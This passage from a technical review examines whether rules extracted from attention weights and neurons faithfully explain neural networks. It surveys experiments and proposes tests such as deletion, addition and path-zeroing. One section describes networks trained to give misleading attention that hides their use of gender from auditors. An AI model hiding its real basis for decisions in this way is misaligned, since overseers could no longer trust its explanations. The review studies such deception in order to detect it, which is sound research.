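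A distractor found in the weights might never matter in practice, so they also looked at real texts. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and on average the feature was less active in those texts. They then took texts that activated first-layer features and added one to four copies of the distracting word at the beginning. The more copies they added, the lower the average activation. This is evidence that distractors have a causal effect, but the paper reports no comparison with neutral words, which would also take up some attention.

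Counting rules were harder to find, and the paper isolates only a few. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. The method also assumes that the feature that attracts attention is the one that affects the output, but a head might attend to the previous token because of its position, while its output depends on that token being an adjective.

Even an accurate list of rules would explain only when a feature inside the model becomes active. The feature's effect on the next word depends on everything the model computes after the attention head.

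### Attention in larger models

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) similarly broke down attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They explained one prompt at a time instead of looking for general rules, and tested their explanations by changing features inside the model.

In one prompt, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they clash. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, attention shifted from the first group to the second and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This result supports an explanation based on the two groups of heads. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with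 the colour in the question, which was plausible, but they found no clear evidence of that.

Another prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". Here the important heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the information available to these heads at "Sally", the model predicted common aunt names instead. They had to make this change in roughly 3–10% of all heads, because other heads began to attend to "Sally" when the first ones stopped. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

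Kamath and colleagues can list the features that raise or lower each earlier token's attention score. But the tokens compete for attention when the scores go through softmax, and the researchers have no automatic way to find the important suppressing effects. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) also divides attention scores in large language models into interpretable parts, but these scores still have to go through softmax.

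When a model attends to fewer tokens, there should be less competition between tokens to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) analyses a model with sparse attention. In one example, a few heads carry information about "large" to a later token and convert it into its opposite, "small".

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, describe attention heads with short Python programs. They gave a language model examples of a head's attention weights and asked it to write a program that reproduces the weights from the text alone. They then replaced the weights of a quarter of the heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and a three-billion-parameter Llama model with the programs' output. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average.

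Hayes and colleagues also switched off the same heads instead of replacing them with programs. In TinyLlama, switching heads off did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter of the heads were affected. On question-answering tests, the two treatments gave nearly the same results until about half of the heads were affected in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Many of the heads that are easiest to describe attend mostly to the first token and contribute little, so a program can match such a head's attention weights almost perfectly and still explain almost nothing about the model's answers. The heads replaced later provide better evidence that the programs capture what heads do, because replacing them did less damage than switching them off.

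For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the program that fitted best was based on examples from a different head. Choosing the best program for each head raised the average overlap with the real attention weights from 0.46 to 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Rules that bypass attention

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) builds rules from the activations of individual neurons rather than from attention. For each answer a classifier can give, it looks for neurons that are more active on inputs with that answer than on others. A threshold turns each neuron's activation into a yes-or-no predicate, and a decision tree combines the predicates into rules with "and", "or" and "not".

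Geng and colleagues read rules from the last layer of DistilBERT, a small transformer, which they used to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. The rules classified 80.58% of the tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model. But the two could still disagree on nearly 39% of the tweets if they made their mistakes on different ones. Geng and colleagues didn't measure agreement on the tweets, but on four smaller benchmarks with simpler networks, it was between 90% and 93%.

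A condition such as "neuron 212 is above 0.4" also means little to a reader. To connect such conditions to words, the researchers masked words and checked whether a rule stopped applying. In the last layer, the main rule for sadness depends on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". Words found this way identified sad tweets with an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. However, translating the rules into words probably loses much of what the rules over neurons capture.

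Rules from the last layer also leave most of the computation unexplained, because by then the network has almost finished classifying the tweet. Rules from the first layer were right only 38.92% of the time.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

A rule from attention might still be useful if it predicts what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* tests this with 270 small transformers that judge strings of brackets. In the training data, every valid string has its brackets properly nested, and every invalid string has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model can therefore get every answer right with either of two rules:

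- **Equal count:** the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting:** the counts are equal, and at no point have more brackets closed than opened.

The rules give different results for the string "())(". It has two opening and two closing brackets, but the second closing bracket comes before the second opening one. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 strings of this type, which a model following the nesting rule should reject.

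All the models had at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they disagreed about the new ones. Sixty-six accepted every new string, as the equal-count rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 followed an unexpected rule and accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. They could not have used this rule on the familiar strings, because it would have produced many errors there.

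The researchers also studied 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. In "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the first auxiliary verb, "does", is also the main one, so moving the first auxiliary to the front gives the same question as moving the main one. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". A model that follows sentence structure produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while a model that relies on word order starts with "Doesn't".

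### Predicting the rule from attention

The researchers looked for attention patterns on familiar inputs that might reveal which rule a model had learned. In the bracket models, they looked for attention heads that separate "violations" from other positions. A violation is a position where more brackets have closed than opened. A head qualified if it separated the two in at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. In the question models, they looked for heads that attend to the main auxiliary just before the model writes the question.

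They then predicted that any model with such a head would follow the nesting rule, or the rule based on sentence structure, on more than half of the new inputs:

| | Bracket models with two or three layers | Question models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 180 | 79 |
| Precision: predictions that were right | 96% | 76% |
| Recall: models following the rule that had such a head | 68% | 85% |

The result for question models is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that every model followed sentence structure would have been right 67% of the time. The figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models did so, given that 59 had the head. Knowing whether a model has the head still helps some with prediction, since about 45 of the 59 models with it followed sentence structure, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it.

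For the bracket models, a further test compared how well attention and the training settings identify models that follow nesting. The settings were the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen model that follows nesting above a randomly chosen one that does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

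| Basis for the prediction | Models with familiar settings | Models with new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that separate violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models with familiar settings, one could make better predictions without using attention or anything else inside the model. Attention was more useful when the settings were new, which is when a developer would most need help.

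The recall of 68% means that about a third of the bracket models that follow nesting have no such head. They may not need one, because uniform attention can still supply the necessary information. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, found an example in another small transformer, trained on brackets nested up to four deep. They converted the network into a program and removed whatever they could while keeping its answers the same on at least 90% of inputs. In the resulting program, attention gives every token the same weight, which yields the proportions of opening and closing brackets. The rule doesn't appear in these weights, because a later step compares the proportions and decides which symbols may come next.

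Huang and colleagues' method worked mainly on models that could handle longer inputs than those in their training data, and failed on the others. The researchers leave language models to future work and doubt that a simple program could describe an entire language model.

### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

Two main types of head separate violations from other positions. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the violations. Sign-matching heads do so if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. To find out whether the heads produce the behaviour they predict, the researchers made all the attention in each bracket model uniform and tested the models again.

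Violation-detecting heads and sign-matching heads are both more common in models that follow the nesting rule. But when the researchers removed the attention patterns, models with violation-detecting heads followed the rule less, while models with sign-matching heads followed it more. The sign-matching heads had therefore been suppressing the rule, even though their presence predicts it. Altering one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions. In the question models, altering the relevant heads changed the use of sentence structure by less than one percentage point on average, so those heads predicted the rule but seemed neither to support nor to suppress it.

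The reversal in the bracket models appears when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the new strings, but the predictions in the first table use behaviour on familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings switch to attending to violations on the new ones. When the researchers grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing the patterns tended to reduce nesting for both types. Heads classified on the new strings also predict nesting, with a precision of 94% and a recall of 53%, so it remains true that a pattern can predict that a model follows a rule and still work against that rule. But the experiment does not show that the heads that give the best predictions generally work against the rule.

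The researchers suggest that the sign-matching heads, which work against the model's own rule, could be a side effect of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The second explanation fits the finding that making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. The models may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar data. The researchers therefore warn that finding no effect after removing a mechanism is weak evidence that the mechanism is unimportant, and this also applies to their own result for the question models.

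Someone who saw a sign-matching head might reasonably write down the rule "reject the string if more brackets have closed than opened at any point". This rule would probably predict the model's answers well, but it would be false to say that the model rejected a string because this head found a violation. Switching off the head to make the model less strict would actually make it stricter.

### Is prediction enough?

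The researchers defend prediction as a goal in its own right. They compare it with genetics, where a study can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without showing that one causes the other. They also argue that causal experiments have problems, because several explanations often fit the same result, and a mechanism that matters on one dataset may not matter on another. Their position is a form of instrumentalism, the view in the philosophy of science that a theory must predict observations but need not describe what is really there. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, had already used an early version of the bracket experiment to argue that intervention is not the only basis for explaining a model's behaviour.

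This is a good argument for using attention to warn about failures. If a certain pattern usually appears with a bad rule, a developer who sees the pattern can test the model more carefully without knowing what the pattern does. It is a weaker argument for presenting the pattern as the reason for a decision, because anyone who wants to correct the decision needs to know what to change.

A correlation without a known cause may also break down when conditions change. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to predict whether language models would answer unfamiliar questions correctly, on tasks that included recalling facts and following instructions. The most reliable predictors were features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour, which gives even people who care only about prediction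 a reason to look for causes.

The bracket experiment could link heads to rules because the researchers had trained hundreds of similar models and knew in advance which rules to look for. Developers of large language models usually have neither advantage. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read a language model's internal activations help with a more realistic task, predicting how changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. AI agents with these tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

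## Convincing rules, rationalisation and the tests that tell them apart

A list of rules can become a post-hoc rationalisation without anyone intending it. Researchers may print the clearest rules, check them against common sense or score them on correctly labelled data. Each of these practices is reasonable and makes the rules more convincing, but none makes them a better description of the network.

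### Picking the sensible rules from a long list

Ma and colleagues chose NSRL's published rules by hand and did not state how far down the ranking they looked. Of the 120 chains possible in the ON task, ten combine one GoalOn step with up to three Top steps. All ten mean "move X onto Y if that is the goal", and nine also require that X, Y or both have nothing on top. Most readers would accept any of the ten as sensible.

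Suppose that training had taught the network nothing, so that its ranking of the 120 chains was a random shuffle. The chance that at least one of the ten sensible rules would appear in the top 20 is

1 − (100/120 × 99/119 × … × 91/111) ≈ 0.85

Someone who read 20 rules and printed the best one would therefore usually have a good rule. In a real network, the rules share their weights, so the sensible ones tend to rise or fall together and the chance of finding one is probably lower. NSRL had also clearly learned its task. But the calculation shows why a sensible rule near the top of the ranking is weak evidence when a person can choose which rules to print.

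### Judging rules by whether they are true

Sadeghian and colleagues asked two computer science students to read the ranked rules that Neural-LP and DRUM had learned for family relations. The students did not know which system had produced which list, and they looked for the first rule that seemed wrong to them. These are the numbers of correct rules that came before it, for paths of up to two steps:

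| Relation | Neural-LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| Father | 2 | 5 |
| Sister | 3 | 10 |
| Uncle | 6 | 6 |

The study is small, with results for only three of the dataset's 12 relations, but it suggests that DRUM ranks true rules higher than Neural-LP does. It does not show that DRUM's rules describe DRUM better than Neural-LP's rules describe Neural-LP, because the students compared the rules with what they knew about families, and nobody compared them with the networks' predictions.

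A test of truth treats two of the rules in Neural-LP's list for "son" simply as mistakes, but they affect the network's scores differently. The first is the false rule mentioned earlier, that a brother is a son. It raises the score of every brother, so anyone who wants to know why the network mistakes brothers for sons needs to see it. The second is that if B is A's son and C's mother, then C is A's son. It has no effect on consistent records, because nobody is both a son and a mother.

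Readers can also easily correct a rule as they read it. One of DRUM's top three rules for "son", as printed, means that if A is B's brother and C is B's mother, then C is A's son. The variables in the conclusion are presumably in the wrong order, since A would be C's son. Yet Sadeghian and colleagues present DRUM's list as free of the kind of error they found in Neural-LP's list.

### Explaining a classifier with rules learned from labels

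Yang and Song call NLIL's approach "effective in explaining decisions of supervised models". Their main evidence comes from Visual Genome, a collection of labelled images, where they learned rules for 150 kinds of object from labels such as "wheel", "shirt" and "wearing". Many rules are sensible, for example that a car is something with a wheel and a window, or that an ear is part of something that also has an eye. Others are odd, such as the rule that anything other than a tree is a bush, which Yang and Song list among NLIL's low-accuracy rules.

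The rules ranked the right label first almost as often as a visual network did (51% against 53%), but had it in their top five much less often (52% against 81%). The top-choice figures measure agreement with the correct labels, not between the rules and the network, so both could be right on as few as 4% of the objects (51 + 53 − 100 = 4). The top-five figures show that their rankings differ, because for at least 29% of the objects the network has the right label in its top five and the rules do not.

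The rules also refer to facts that the network never receives. Its input is a list of visual features, with no labels for "wheel" or "wearing". The features may well contain information about wheels, but nobody looked inside the network to see whether it uses that information. If the network often mistook buses for trucks, rules learned from correct labels would not reveal that mistake.

NLIL's rules are a good account of which objects tend to occur together in the images and of NLIL's own classifications. To explain the visual network, Yang and Song would have had to learn rules from the network's answers, including the wrong ones, and then check how often the rules matched its answers on new images.

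### Attention that hides what a network uses

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when somebody intends to mislead. Their networks classified short biographies as describing either a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers strengthened this imbalance to make the networks more likely to use gender. A network with a recurrent encoder classified 96.4% of the biographies correctly, compared with 93.3% for one trained without the gender words.

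The researchers then trained a version with misleading attention. The share of attention on words such as "she" and "Mr." fell from 50.3% to less than 0.1%, with no loss of accuracy. Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from each network, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions and none of the misleading network's.

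The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The ordinary network scored 3.00 and the misleading one 2.67. A third network, trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method for making attention as different as possible, scored 1.00. It also hid the influence of gender, but usually highlighted a single uninformative word. The second network's more convincing display still highlighted useful words such as "medicine" and left out only the gender words. A list of rules can mislead in the same way if all its rules are accurate but an embarrassing one is missing.

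These results show that an auditor cannot rule out the use of gender just because the gender words have low weights, but not that ordinary training produces deceptive attention.

### Do convincing explanations increase trust in wrong answers?

Several recent studies have measured how explanations affect people's reliance on AI. None of the studies described below used logical rules, so they are only indirect evidence about rules read from attention weights.

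*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people agree more often with a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. When the model was wrong and gave no sources, people who saw an explanation answered correctly 17.2% of the time, less often than people who saw no explanation.

Experience with AI seems to help people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where an AI's suggestion differed from a person's first choice. Among people with no experience of AI, explanations in words persuaded 76.7% to switch when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Among people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%.

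Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult exam problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answers, while others also saw R1's reasoning or arguments that a different model had written afterwards:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
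|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| R1's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not fully support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase acceptance of answers regardless of whether they are correct. R1's reasoning did not increase acceptance of wrong answers, and one-sided arguments increased it by only 3.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 25 people in each group.

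The last column is more relevant to rationalisation because it shows how often participants thought an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. One-sided arguments scored highest, although the model that wrote them had not produced the answers. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a related experiment in which, when the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

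Explanations do not always increase reliance. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of what would have to change for an AI to give a different output. Only those that gave a range of values significantly increased reliance, and this increase disappeared when the researchers hid important information from the participants. Together, the studies suggest that explanations often make people more willing to accept an answer, but that the size of the effect on wrong answers varies a lot.

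People who learn to catch wrong answers will not necessarily recognise unfaithful explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give a wrong answer and still explain faithfully how it reached that answer. Finding out whether a rule is faithful requires tests on the network.

### Running the rules in place of the network

The most direct test is to give the rules and the network the same inputs and count how often their outputs differ. Tena Cucala and colleagues did this for Neural-LP and found that its rules often recovered less than 3% of its predictions. The rules pass if they almost never miss one of the network's predictions or produce an extra one, on inputs that were not used to choose the rules. If the rules and the network agree on all of 300 randomly chosen cases, one can be about 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of cases of that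 kind.

The disagreement rate between the rules and the network should include only pairs for which at least one of them predicts a relation. A graph of 1,000 people has a million ordered pairs, so if the network predicts 500 uncles, an empty list of rules agrees with it on 99.95% of all pairs.

This test cannot detect a rule that gives the right outputs but misdescribes how the network computes them, such as a language model's claim that it adds numbers by the method taught in school. It can also miss disagreements on unusual inputs, because random samples seldom include them.

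### Deleting and adding facts

Another test is to delete a fact that the rule names and run the network again. The rule passes if the deletion changes the decision or lowers the score by about as much as the rule is supposed to contribute, and if deleting similar facts that the rule does not name has less effect.

The opposite test adds the facts in the rule's condition to a case where nothing else supports the decision. The rule passes if the network now makes the decision. Both tests are necessary, as the uncle network with its decision threshold of 0.3 shows. The second column below concerns two of the four brothers whom the network wrongly classifies as each other's uncles:

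| | "A parent's brother is an uncle" (Frank and Cleo) | "A brother is an uncle" (two of four brothers) |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| After deleting the link from the first person to his sibling | 0 | 0.12 |
| Only the rule's condition in the graph | 0.54 | 0.20 |

Both rules pass the deletion test, because each score falls below 0.3. Only the first passes the addition test. Being brothers is necessary for the second decision but not enough to produce it.

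As with the split network, deletion can miss a real cause unless researchers delete facts in groups. Addition can show that a condition is enough in a nearly empty graph, but in a real graph other facts may cancel the effect if the network has negative weights.

Both tests are harder to interpret for NSRL because its attention weights depend on the whole scene. Deleting one fact may change the weights of every path. The deletion can also create an impossible position, such as a block that stands on nothing, and the agent may behave differently just because the position is strange.

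### Setting the weights of a path to zero

Researchers can remove only the named path's contribution and leave the facts unchanged, as in the experiment suggested earlier for NSRL. The rule passes if this affects the decision or its score clearly more than removing an equally large contribution from another path does.

Pruthi and colleagues' results show how this test can fail. They trained networks with misleading attention to tell from pronouns whether a biography was about a man or a woman, then set the attention on the pronouns to zero. The network with a recurrent encoder was still right more than 99% of the time. It could not have done so well without the pronouns, but its encoder had already passed their information to neighbouring words.

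In a simpler network that processed each word separately, zeroing the same weights reduced accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. The pronouns had received at most a few percent of the attention, but the network had learned larger numbers to represent them, which made up for the low weights. Neural-LP cannot compensate in this way, because its matrices contain only 0s and 1s. NSRL might, because the MLP after its path scores can multiply a small score by a large weight. Researchers should therefore test some low-confidence paths as well as those at the top of the list.

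### Controls for extraction and selection

Researchers can also check whether the rules look sensible only because of how people extract and choose them. One control is to extract rules from an untrained network with random weights and select from them in the usual way. Readers then rate these rules and the trained network's rules without knowing which network each list came from. Sadeghian and colleagues' study could have done this by giving the two students one more list. The method passes if readers clearly prefer the trained network's rules.

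A stricter control is to train a network on altered answers, such as family records changed so that every brother counts as an uncle and no parent's brother does. A faithful method should then rank "brothers are uncles" first. If the published rules leave it out and still include "a parent's brother is an uncle", they reflect what the person who chose them expected to find.

These controls show whether the published rules depend on what the network learned, but not whether the rules produce its decisions. NSRL could pass both controls even if its MLP counted a high path score against a move.

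Researchers can limit the effect of hand selection by fixing the procedure before they look at any rules. For NSRL, they would have to decide which training run to use, which scenes to calculate the weights from, how many rules to print and how to treat near-duplicates. They would then print every rule that qualifies, with its confidence. They pass this test if someone else who follows the same instructions gets the same list.

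A fixed procedure that prints the uncle network's top five rules would have to include four false ones. But the person who writes the procedure may already know which settings, such as a high extraction threshold, produce attractive lists. Publishing the lists for several thresholds would expose a threshold chosen for that reason.

### When an imperfect rule is still useful

A rule that fails some of these tests can still be useful. Krajna and colleagues distinguish explanations that justify a decision from those used for monitoring and debugging, and the two purposes require different levels of accuracy.

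A developer looking for faults can use a rule to decide what to test next. Given NSRL's first rule, "if the goal is to have X on Y, move X onto Y", the developer could try positions where another block covers Y and see whether the agent attempts an invalid move. If the rule is wrong, the developer has lost only the time spent on the experiment. This works only if the developer can run experiments and sees the strange rules as well as the sensible ones, since the strange ones are more likely to point to a fault.

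A user who cannot run experiments needs a rule that helps predict what the network will do, including when it will be wrong. Researchers can measure this by asking two groups to predict the network's decisions, one with the rule and one without it. If the group with the rule is more confident but no more accurate, the rule has not helped. The user also needs to know what share of decisions the rule covers. A sound rule that covers 3% of them can be useful for those cases, as long as nobody presents it as an explanation of the rest.

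Justifying a decision to the person it affects requires more. According to Krajna and colleagues, European data protection law gives people the right to have certain automated decisions explained and to challenge them. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and gives the rule "refuse applicants with an unpaid debt", but the refusal actually came from the sum of many other paths through the network. The applicant pays off the debt, applies again and gets another refusal. The bank could have found the error before giving its reason by deleting the debt from the applicant's record and rerunning the network.
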